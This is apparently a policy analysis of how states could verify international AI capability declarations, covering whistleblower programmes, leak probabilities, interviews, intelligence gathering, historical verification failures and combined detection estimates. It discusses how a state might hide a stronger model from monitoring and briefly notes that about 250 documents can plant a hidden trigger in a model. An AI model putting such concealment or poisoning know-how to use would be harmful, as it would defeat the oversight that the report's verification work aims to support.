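| Researchers and engineers | That a training run took place, which model it started from, and whether the declaration describes it correctly | Whether another team has a stronger model |
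| Evaluators | A model's scores, the test conditions and whether the safeguards were on | Whether the developer has trained the model further since |
| Data-centre staff | That a site exists, roughly how many chips it has and when they were busy | What the chips were computing |
| Contractors and suppliers | Deliveries of chips, cooling equipment and power | Who would use the site, and for what |
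| Military and intelligence users | That they use a model missing from the list, and what it can do for them | How it would score on the agreed tests |
| Senior officials and executives | That somebody decided to leave a model off | Technical details |

An evaluator's report would be the most useful, because it could contradict the declaration directly. Suppose the best listed model scores 162, the margin is three points, and an evaluator reports an unlisted model that scored 171 under the agreed conditions. If she is right, the declaration is false. If a technician reported an undeclared building full of chips, inspectors would learn only where to look.

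A state that also tried to defeat the monitoring of its data centres would need more accomplices. Tampering with a chip or a network tap takes specialists in hardware security, and there are few of them. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200, including graduate students. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give each a chance to report.

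### The chance that somebody talks

If there are N insiders, each has the same chance p of reporting in any year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report in t years is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate p. Grimes wanted to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing would soon have come to light, so he chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. He took three secrets that people had exposed, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. From that, he calculated the yearly chance of exposure per person.

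His lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. His highest, about 245 in a million, comes from the FBI's crime laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work. The third case, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure as the NSA programme. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates to a hidden model, along with an assumed chance of 1 in 1,000.

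| Yearly chance per insider | 100 insiders, two years | 1,000 insiders, two years | 1,000 insiders, three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (NSA) | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 245 in a million (FBI laboratory) | 5% | 39% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 18% | 86% | 22% |

The chance of a report ranges from almost zero to very high across these rows, and nobody has measured which row fits an AI developer. The last column matters most for a declaration, because a stronger model may be worth hiding for only a few months. Even at 1 in 1,000, a report in that time would be unlikely.

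Grimes's own formula gives somewhat lower chances when leaks are common. For 1,000 insiders at 1 in 1,000, it gives 72 per cent over two years, because it limits the average to one leak a year however many people know the secret. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a separate error that affected groups whose size changes over time, but left his results for groups of constant size unchanged.

Critics have concentrated on the formula's inputs. One commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called them "completely unsupportable". Hagen (2022) gives the most detailed criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, pointing out that Grimes used only three cases, all of which ended in exposure, and that nobody knows how many comparable secrets have survived. Leaving out the secrets that survived makes p too high.

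Hagen also objects that Grimes counted everyone in each institution, which makes p too low. Grimes treated all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about the surveillance programme, though he acknowledged that the real number was probably much smaller. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,400 per person. With 1,000 insiders over two years, the chance of a report would then be 56 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent. The two errors work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

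Hagen also objects, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, that Snowden, Whitehurst and the Tuskegee whistleblower Peter Buxtun were not conspirators. They worked for the institutions and found out what was going on. This suggests that, for a hidden AI model, the relevant count is of everyone in a position to notice it, which could include an accountant who sees an odd bill or an engineer on a neighbouring team. A state can reduce that number by dividing the work so that few people see more than their own part. Many of those who train the model may not know that it is missing from the declaration.

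The assumption of independence may be the weakest part of the calculation. Grimes also treats leaks as independent events in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. But a security service would choose the staff of a secret project for loyalty, watch them, and probably make sure they knew what had happened to earlier leakers. If these measures worked on one person, they would probably work on most of the others. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they prevent every report, and that otherwise each of 1,000 insiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting each year. The chance of at least one report over two years then falls from 86 per cent to 43 per cent, and even with 100,000 insiders it could not exceed 50 per cent.

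This affects how much a rival can learn from hearing nothing. If Washington starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that Beijing has a hidden model, two years without a report would lower it to about 1.5 per cent in the independent case and to 6 per cent in the case with screening. At Grimes's lowest rate, Washington's suspicion would hardly change.

The rate also depends on how much people lose by reporting. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. The article mentions Chelsea Manning, whom the United States punished for revealing government secrets, as a sign of how much a person can lose. An agreement cannot make people less loyal, but it can reduce what they lose by reporting and increase the reward.

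### A channel for narrow, private reports

Baker and colleagues propose a formal reporting programme that both states accept in advance. Under it, an employee could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where inspectors might find more, but could not hand over models, data or code. For a capability declaration, the main question could simply be "Do you know of a stronger model than the ones on this list?" The employee might add the name of a training run, a date or a building. Inspectors would keep the report out of the press.

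The states would also agree on what inspectors may ask. Employees could then alert their own side if an inspector started probing for trade secrets, which should make the programme easier for companies to accept.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the state regularly send relevant employees, in person, to a building that the inspectors have secured, perhaps a small office near the developer's own. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not identify a whistleblower. A telephone line or website would not be enough, because a government that wanted to hide a model could block or alter messages. Encryption does not help someone whose computer the security service has already broken into, or who types under a camera.

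The employee also needs to know what the state has declared. Baker and colleagues describe a simple arrangement for this, using an ordinary computer:

1. The state loads the parts of the declaration that concern the employee's work.
2. A representative of each side stays in the room, but neither can see the screen.
3. The employee reads the entries and can later tell the inspectors privately if anything is wrong or missing.
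4. The inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the material, to check that the employee saw the same claims that the state had made elsewhere.

Regular visits make silence more informative. Without them, a rival that hears nothing cannot tell whether the staff have nothing to report, have not seen the declaration or are too frightened to call. After the visits, it at least knows that several hundred people read the relevant entries and had a private chance to object. Two half-hour visits a year by each of 1,000 employees would take 1,000 hours, less than one interviewer's working year. Suppliers would be harder to cover, because TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 staff, and inspectors could see only the most relevant.

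A dishonest state would keep at home anyone who knew about the hidden model. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways for inspectors to notice these absences. They could compare the visitors with the names on publications and social media, check that each visitor knows what someone in that job should know, and ask whether the team is a normal size. Visitors could also report that colleagues were missing. These methods would work better at a company than in a classified programme, whose staff don't publish and may be unknown to anyone outside it.

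Rewards could persuade some insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives the example of three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. They received $83 million after a settlement of $415 million. A false declaration would not normally lead to a fine, so the two states would have to set aside money for rewards. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that inspectors can confirm independently, since large rewards also attract invented ones.

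For someone who has exposed their own government's secret, a safe place to live may matter more than money. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a possible incentive. Asylum would presumably have to cover the person's family as well, or the state could threaten the family instead. Baker and colleagues are not sure that any of these measures would overcome a state's major effort to divide up the work and select loyal staff.

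### Choosing who receives the report

A national regulator would be the easiest recipient to set up, because employees would be reporting to their own government. It could help when a company has hidden a strong model from that government. If an OpenAI employee told an American regulator about such a model a month before the declaration was due, the US government could still add it to the list. But a regulator would help little if the government itself had decided to leave the model off.

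The cases Grimes used also show that institutions can ignore internal complaints. Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI ignored several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. Buxtun's managers did not take his worries about the Tuskegee study seriously either, according to Dentith, and he eventually went to the press.

The two states could instead set up a joint body in which American and Chinese officials receive each report together, so that neither government could suppress it. However, an employee would have to accuse her government in front of its officials. Anonymity would not protect her for long if only ten people could have known what she described.

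A neutral body, staffed from countries that both sides trust, could keep an insider's identity from both governments. It could investigate her report, then ask the accused state for a particular record or model. The request might reveal the source, so the body should hide it among routine ones. If inspectors were already asking for 300 training records, the state would have trouble telling which request, if any, came from a tip. The main difficulty would be finding staff whom neither Washington nor Beijing had recruited as informants.

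An employee could also report directly to the rival state. This would be the fastest route, and no intermediary could block the report. But most states would treat it as espionage, with some justification, because someone who secretly passes a warning to a foreign government could pass it a model file the same way. The state would find it hard to tell her from an agent recruited by the rival's intelligence service. Baker and colleagues expect that states may accept a formal programme as legitimate because it differs from spying.

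A neutral body therefore seems the best choice to receive reports about a government, and the national regulator could also take reports about a company. Employees should be free to choose between them. If they had to go to the regulator first, a dishonest government would have time to move the model and find out who had talked.

### What the law protects now

American AI employees have weak protection even when they speak to their own government or the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left the company in 2024, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind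 complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and the dismissal may lead other employees to keep quiet whether or not it was retaliation.

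Congress has been considering a remedy since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain AI dangers. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups had written in support of the bill and that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI employees from coming forward.

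The bill has not become law. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that avoids a vote if no senator objects, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Even if the bill passes, it may not cover the report a rival needs most, which is that a strong model is missing from a declaration. As Legal 500 describes it, the bill covers security failures that could let foreigners steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Leaving a model out of a declaration need not involve any of these, since the company may have stored the model securely and broken no law. Congress could close this gap by making it an offence for a developer to give the government false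 information for a declaration. An employee who reported a false answer would then be reporting a violation of federal law.

State law could change too. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its sponsors. It would require developers to report safety incidents and accept independent reviews, among other duties, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Those duties might reveal some hidden models. But an agreement should not depend on any one state's employee protections, because Congress could override them.

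Government employees come under a different law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Legal 500 notes that it protects most federal civil servants who expose illegality, waste or corruption. Keeping a model secret with the president's approval might not count as any of these, unless Congress had made the declaration's terms binding in American law.

None of this is designed for reports to foreign inspectors. Both governments would have to promise that reporting through the agreed channel is not a crime, even for people in classified programmes and whatever their secrecy laws say. Intelligence services would resist this strongly. A government could also break the promise quietly, by dismissing someone a year later and giving another reason. The regular visits would provide some protection, because inspectors would notice if an employee was no longer there and could ask to see her. This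 protection would matter most in China, where foreign reporters and courts would be less likely to find out what had happened.

At present, silence from employees of American companies is probably more informative than silence from employees of Chinese ones. Employees of American developers have already told reporters about unreleased models despite weak protection, so a rival has some reason to expect them to do so again. It has much less reason to expect this of Chinese engineers, or of people who work on classified systems in either country.

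### Interviewing staff who do not want to report

Inspectors can also learn from employees who do not intend to report anything. In an interview, an employee may reveal a hidden model by mistake, or give an account that does not match the records. Suppose the declaration lists no model that was ready for testing in March. If an evaluator mentions that she spent March running intrusion tests, inspectors can ask which model she tested. They might also ask several programmers separately which model they use for daily work, and compare the answers with the declared models.

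A group can agree on a false story, but its members then have to remember it, which is harder if the declaration is detailed. As with whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to an agreed set of questions to avoid exposing unrelated secrets.

Inspectors can fairly easily reach somebody who knows about a hidden model. If 30 of a developer's 1,000 employees know about it and inspectors interview 100 employees at random, they have a 96 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 30. Getting that person to reveal anything is much harder. If each of the 30 has a 5 per cent chance of contradicting the declaration in an interview, inspectors have only a 14 per cent chance of hearing a contradiction. Interviewing all 1,000 employees would raise that to 79 per cent.

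Honest people make mistakes as well. If each of 1,000 honest employees answers 20 questions and gets 1 per cent of the answers wrong, about 180 of them will contradict the declaration at least once. Inspectors should therefore give little weight to a single contradiction. They have a much better reason to ask for records if three people from different teams mention the same unlisted training run.

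A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more powerful. Baker and colleagues say that this would take better technology than exists, and because it could be abused, they do not recommend developing it. A moderately accurate machine would not help much. If it caught 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest people, then among the same 1,000 employees it would flag 24 of the 30 who were lying and 97 of the 970 who were not. About four out of five of the people it flagged would be innocent.

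A much better lie detector might do more harm than good, even for verification. Inspectors could not keep the technology to themselves, and a government could use it on every employee who came back from the inspectors' office to find out whether they had reported anything.

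## What intelligence agencies could learn about an undeclared model

Inspectors need a state's permission to interview its staff, but an intelligence agency can recruit someone inside a secret project, intercept its communications or break into its computers without permission, whether or not the two states have an agreement. Baker and colleagues expect intelligence gathering to be more adversarial than their other layers of verification and harder for third parties to check.

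### Finding a project and measuring its model

A state may leave weaker models off its list, so discovering a secret AI project does not show that its declaration is false. An agency also has to learn that the unlisted model outperforms the best listed one by more than the agreed margin. If the agency wants inspectors or other governments to act, it then has to convince people who cannot see its sources.

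| Method | Learning that a project exists | Learning that its model beats the list | Proving it to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited agent | Names, sites, budgets | Only if the agent sees test results | Weak without documents |
| Intercepted communications | Hiring, chip orders, payments | Only if staff discuss scores | A recording may convince, but it shows which channel the agency can read |
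| Network intrusion | Possible if the project's network is reachable | Internal test reports, or a copy of the model | Files are easy to forge, and showing them reveals the intrusion |

An intelligence agency can learn that a secret project exists more easily than it can learn the model's test scores. A human source may report only that the model is "much better" than the declared ones, and even an exact score is hard to interpret without the test conditions. Ideally, the agency would copy the model and run the agreed tests itself.

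This is why Lohn thought China would have to steal Mythos to assess it, although China could also have trusted Anthropic's published test results or had an agent at one of the organisations with access run the tests. Neither option would exist for a model that a ministry used on a closed network and never mentioned.

Agencies also need their sources in place early. If recruiting an evaluator took a year from the first rumour of a project, the frontier would move by about 14 points in that time. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American agencies start now. It proposed that they target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, the laboratories' computer systems and the companies that maintain them. Under its proposal, analysts from different agencies would share all the raw material, and outside AI specialists would help them interpret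 it.

The institute also wants the agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other country's cooperation, using satellites, human agents, intercepts and records of the chip trade. It reasons that Washington may want an agreement before engineers have finished the taps and sensors, and that intelligence agencies would then probably have to certify the other side's compliance. Such monitoring would help most with finding large undeclared data centres, and would reveal much less about the models inside them.

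### Why human sources may matter more

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Mulligan is a former CIA officer now at RAND, and the views are his own. He expects AI to make satellite analysis and interception cheap enough for many states to do well, so states will need another way to gain an advantage over rivals. Human sources can also reach computers that have no outside connection.

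His other main reason is that AI can flood communications with fakes. If a state generated ten false phone calls for every real one, only one call in eleven would be genuine. An agent might not know what was said in a call but could confirm that it took place. The same would apply to intercepted messages about a model's test scores.

Mulligan lists the performance of frontier models among the subjects that should interest governments, but he doubts that most case officers, who recruit and handle agents, would recognise useful information about it. He suggests giving all of them basic AI training. He also says that many AI researchers are uneasy about their work, and that some may care more about whether anyone can control AI than about which country leads. Such a researcher might give a foreign government a test score for reasons other than money or patriotism.

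The article covers what agencies should do but offers little evidence of how well they do it. Mulligan gives several reasons for caution. A would-be agent with an impressive job title can use a language model to invent a steady supply of plausible reports. Cameras and facial recognition software make it harder to meet a real agent safely, and recordings let a security service search for suspicious meetings long afterwards. Human sources also become less useful as AI systems take over work and fewer people see the results.

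### Inferring a model from its effects

An agency with no source inside a project can look for the model's effects outside it. Baker and colleagues mention economic, scientific and military effects, but warn that these may appear only after the model has caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. It may also be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from ordinary work, a declared model or a hidden one.

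A sudden rise in attacks through previously unknown software flaws would be one sign of a strong hidden model, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber can reportedly find such flaws in large numbers. But the attackers might also have saved up flaws for years, bought them, or stolen them from American AI companies, which according to Lohn hold thousands that nobody has repaired yet. He also describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. A wave of attacks from China could therefore rely on an American model, so the number of attacks alone would reveal little about China's best model.

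A run of mathematical or scientific results is easier to investigate. The rival could give the same problems to the best listed model, with plenty of computing time, and see how many it solves. The rival would have to use a version trained before the results came out, because a later one might reproduce answers from its training data. If the model solved most of the problems, the results could be explained without a stronger model. If it solved almost none, the remaining explanations would include a hidden model, a foreign model and the work of exceptional mathematicians. A careful state would avoid the test by keeping its results secret or using the model only for AI research.

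Researchers and chips may also disappear from public work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Similar silence would be less revealing in AI, because the leading companies already publish little about their methods, and a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one of them. Thirty well-known researchers from different companies going quiet in the same month and moving to the same city would be more suspicious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough that an agency could plausibly watch for this.

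Chips are a weaker clue, because a cloud company that stops renting out 20,000 of them may have sold them, found a large private customer or needed them for its own products. The same paper suggests looking for hiring and chip rentals in financial records, but notes that AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme.

None of these signs would be conclusive alone. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a stronger unlisted model, and then sees a sign that is three times as likely to appear if the model exists as if it does not. Its estimate should rise to 25 per cent. That would justify investigating further, but an accusation would still probably be wrong.

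### The Soviet bomb of 1949

In the late 1940s, American analysts working from outside the Soviet Union badly misjudged when it would have an atomic bomb. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's predecessor estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would have one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, CIA analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

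The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only a few months, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test. The error was about ten months measured from the earliest possible date, and almost four years from the most probable date. At the AI frontier's current pace, even a ten-month error would amount to about 12 points.

The analysts had good evidence but did not use it. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other use could explain so much of it. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the source's production figures.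 Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

They rejected this because geological surveys from before the war suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. At 60 tons a month, it would have used up its estimated reserves in less than four years. But it had usable deposits in the Urals that they did not know about. A rival that relied too heavily on an estimate of hidden chips could make the same mistake. It might dismiss an agent's report of a very strong model because it believed the state had too few chips to train one, when the state had more chips than the rival estimated or a better training method.

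Steury thinks the analysts also relied too much on America's own experience. The Soviet Union had help from captured German scientists and from spies inside the American project, and it knew that a bomb would work. Analysts who base their estimate of a hidden AI project on the time and compute an American company needed could similarly overlook distillation and theft.

Detecting the test itself went much better. On 3 September an American aircraft carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska and collected radioactive particles. According to Burr, this was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes. Those false alarms did little damage because scientists could investigate each one before anybody made an accusation. This time, separate laboratories found fresh fission products, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.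 A trained model releases no debris, so agencies could collect 112 suspicious signs of a hidden model and have no laboratory test to show which one was real.

### Natanz and Iraq

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly named the site of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. By then, Iran had been working on enrichment for about 17 years. The source of the group's information is still disputed, and American intelligence may already have known about the site. The group did not correctly identify the plant's purpose, but a few months later a Washington institute used satellite images to show that it was probably for enrichment. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw more than 100 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and halls meant to hold tens of thousands.

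The group's claim was useful because it named a place that others could check, even if they distrusted the group. An exile who named a secret data centre could start a similar process. But if the exile reported only that a secret model scored 171, outsiders would have nothing to photograph, and the operators might move or delete the file before inspectors arrived. Outside experts disputed later claims the group made about Iranian sites, so its success with Natanz did not make it a reliable source.

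In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that December and said it had no such weapons. The American government called the declaration false. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

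Official inquiries in 2004 and 2005 found errors at several stages. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball had invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts relied heavily on his reports although US officers had not been able to question him properly. The CIA also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for centrifuges, while experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets.

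Analysts also treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no indication of a revived nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. A state accused of hiding an AI model could find it just as hard to clear itself. If inspectors search a building and find no model, the accuser can still claim that somebody copied the file and wiped the disks.

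An agency that had just missed a strong Chinese model would probably be quicker to believe that China had another. Agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and the British inquiry concluded that overreaction to earlier errors had affected the 2002 assessments of Iraq's weapons.

Error rates calculated from these cases would be unreliable. The cases are famous partly because the agencies failed or the stakes were high, and many successful operations remain secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, similarly notes that public information gives little idea of what agencies can achieve against hidden data centres by combining their methods. The cases do show that both kinds of error can last for years, and that more evidence does not help if analysts reject whatever contradicts their assumptions.

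### What spying costs

Agencies often cannot use intelligence without revealing how they got it. If the United States announced that China had an unlisted model with a score of 171, Chinese security officers would look for whoever had seen that number. Mulligan writes that an exposed agent can expect imprisonment at best. In 1949, Truman did not explain how the United States had detected the Soviet nuclear test, though the Soviet Union soon found out from its spies at the British embassy.

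An agency could get its source out of the country first. The commentary on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites a 1949 US law that allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle in the United States with their immediate families. But a source who has left can't tell the agency about the next model.

An intelligence agency could also pass a tip to inspectors, who would hide it among their routine requests, as they would a whistleblower's report. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. They warn that letting an international body do its own spying would expose every member to new risks. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a tip is genuine, since a state could use false ones to send them into a rival's most sensitive buildings.

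Network intrusion is especially risky because the victim cannot tell what the intruder intends. Access that lets an American agency read a Chinese developer's test reports may also let it copy the model or alter the training data. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A Chinese engineer who found the intrusion would have to assume that the model had been tampered with, and might be unable to confirm that it was still safe to use. Beijing could treat the operation as preparation for sabotage even if Washington only wanted to check a test score.

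China probably has an easier task spying on American commercial models than the United States has spying on Chinese ones. American developers hire from all over the world, and Lohn notes that many are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Chinese developers work under a much more powerful domestic security service, and in 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Both countries would struggle to spy on each other's classified models.

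There seems to be little public Chinese writing on how Beijing might detect an undeclared American model. The Ministry of State Security regularly warns citizens about foreign spies, including those seeking technology, but these warnings are about protecting Chinese secrets. The scarcity of published work does not mean that Beijing is uninterested.

Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third state might trust the United States to check China, and China to check the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. This would guard better against missed violations than against false accusations. In 2003, several governments with access to some of the American evidence on Iraq did not accept Washington's conclusion, which turned out to be wrong.

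### A rule against interfering with verification

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to tolerate some forms of spying. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, each side was to use its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check compliance. The text, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, forbids them to interfere with each other's means or use deliberate concealment that impedes them. Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting this precedent.

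A companion agreement on offensive missiles used the same rule, except that neither side had to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons (text reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Soviet Union could not put a roof over a missile silo to hide it from satellites, but it could keep building submarines indoors if it already did so. A joint commission dealt with disputes. The Soviet Union used it to complain about shelters that American crews had placed over missile silos during construction work, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

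*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means to AI, and counts satellite images, signals collection and other remote sensing as such means. The 1972 treaty protected only methods consistent with international law, so it did not protect the use of recruited agents, and it would be hard to argue that it covers breaking into a company's network. An AI version would therefore mostly protect the search for data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* concludes that national technical means have limited ability to identify violations in software. A stronger, undeclared version of a declared model would be a violation of that kind.

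The ban on concealment would also need limits. It could forbid a state to put a data centre inside a smelter to disguise its heat, or to jam a satellite photographing the site. It could not sensibly forbid encryption, which developers need to protect their models from thieves. Missile negotiators faced a milder version of this problem, and their 1979 treaty banned encryption of the signals a missile sends during a test flight only where it would impede verification. That compromise was workable in principle because the signals revealed a missile's performance without letting anyone build a copy. The data that would prove a model's capability beyond doubt are its weights, which would let anyone who obtained them copy the model.

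States might instead agree not to fabricate evidence for the other side's agencies to find, such as fake phone calls about test scores or false training records. Even this would conflict with ordinary security work. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies help AI companies track and mislead foreign spies, but a false file planted to waste a thief's time would also mislead a government trying to check a declaration. The agreement could allow decoys inside company networks and forbid them in anything the state submits to inspectors, though spies would still have to work out which stolen files were real.

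## How much confidence the sources give together

An agency that doubts a stolen training log can compare it with the state's declaration, power readings from the data centre named in the log, and what employees have told inspectors. Nuclear inspectors routinely compare sources in this way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools, which draw on three streams of information: what a state reports, what the IAEA collects through inspections, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other states. Analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. A state can make its own documents agree with each other, but it has much less control over the other two streams.

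Comparing sources only helps if at least two of them could reveal the same omission. For some missing AI models, only one could.

### Which source covers which omission

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that inspectors have the access each method needs.

| Missing model | Accounting at known data centres | Search for hidden chips | Insiders | Intelligence | Only insiders or intelligence could help if |
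|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased company model | Strong | None | Strong, because many employees know of it | Moderate | Inspectors cannot see training records |
| Classified model trained in a known data centre | Strong at an open site, none at an exempt one | None | Weak to moderate, because staff are few and vetted | Moderate | The site is exempt |
| Model trained on hidden chips | None, unless the state later runs it at a known site | Moderate for large sites, weak for scattered ones | Moderate, since builders and suppliers may also notice | Moderate | The chips are too few to stand out in the count |
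| Stronger version of a declared model | Moderate for long training runs, weak for short ones | Weak | Moderate for a large team, weak for a small one | Weak without test scores | The extra training used a few hundred chips |

The last row is the most worrying. A few dozen people could do the extra training, and Baker and colleagues doubt that methods based on personnel are reliable when a violation needs so few people. So the remaining sources are weakest in the same case where the others fail. The same is true of a stolen model that a state runs on a small scale.

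Hardware might eventually fill part of this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in chips, or network taps that capture all traffic between chips, could show that every copy of a model's weights is encrypted and that only monitored chips can decrypt it. A developer could not then train a declared model further in an unmonitored building. But the protection would not cover copies made before the encryption began, and neither technology is ready.

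Classified sites might not need a full exemption either. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes research on data centres that fit inside shipping containers. Both sides would check the hardware in a controlled setting, and the military could then move the container to a secret location, where monitoring would continue. This would address the fear that inspections help an enemy choose targets, though each container would need monitoring equipment that both sides trusted.

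A state that wants to hide a model can work out the same table. Baker and colleagues assume that it would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would find 80 per cent of secret training runs at known data centres but only 20 per cent of those on hidden chips, a well-informed state would use hidden chips. It would do the same if better meters raised the 80 per cent to 95.

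The state could also combine methods. It might do half of a training run with unexplained compute at known data centres and the other half on hidden chips, with each half too small to raise an alarm. Baker and colleagues would therefore halve the threshold for each check, but inspectors already struggle to measure total compute accurately enough for the original thresholds.

### A worked example with invented numbers

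The following example shows how to combine the sources. All its probabilities are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a model that should be on its list but is not. If the model exists, compute accounting with inspections has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it, insiders have a 40 per cent chance and intelligence has a 30 per cent chance. The sources succeed or fail independently and never raise a false alarm. If p is the initial estimate and m is the chance that all three miss a real hidden model, Washington's estimate after hearing nothing should be:

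p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Here m is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.21. In 1,000 such situations, China would have a hidden model in 200, and all three sources would miss it in 42 of those. Washington would also hear nothing in the 800 situations without a hidden model. China would therefore have a hidden model in 42 of the 842 situations in which Washington heard nothing, or 5 per cent.

If China kept the project so secret that every detection rate fell by half, the sources would miss 102 of the 200 models. Washington's estimate would then fall only to about 11 per cent.

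Washington would not know how well China had guarded the project. If tight and ordinary secrecy were equally likely, the sources would miss 72 of the 200 models, 51 of them from tightly guarded projects. After silence from the sources, the estimated chance of a hidden model would be about 8 per cent. The longer Washington hears nothing, the more it should expect any hidden model to be well guarded, and the less it should learn from further silence.

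The result also depends on the kind of omission. If China ran a stolen model on a few dozen chips, compute accounting would reveal almost nothing about it. That would leave only insiders and intelligence, and if their rates stayed the same, the estimate would fall from 20 per cent to between 9 and 10 per cent.

The time detection takes makes a larger difference. If the detection rates of 50, 40 and 30 per cent covered two years, with the chance of discovery spread evenly over that time, the estimate would still be about 17 per cent after three months without a report. A hidden model might lose most of its advantage before the sources had much chance to reveal it.

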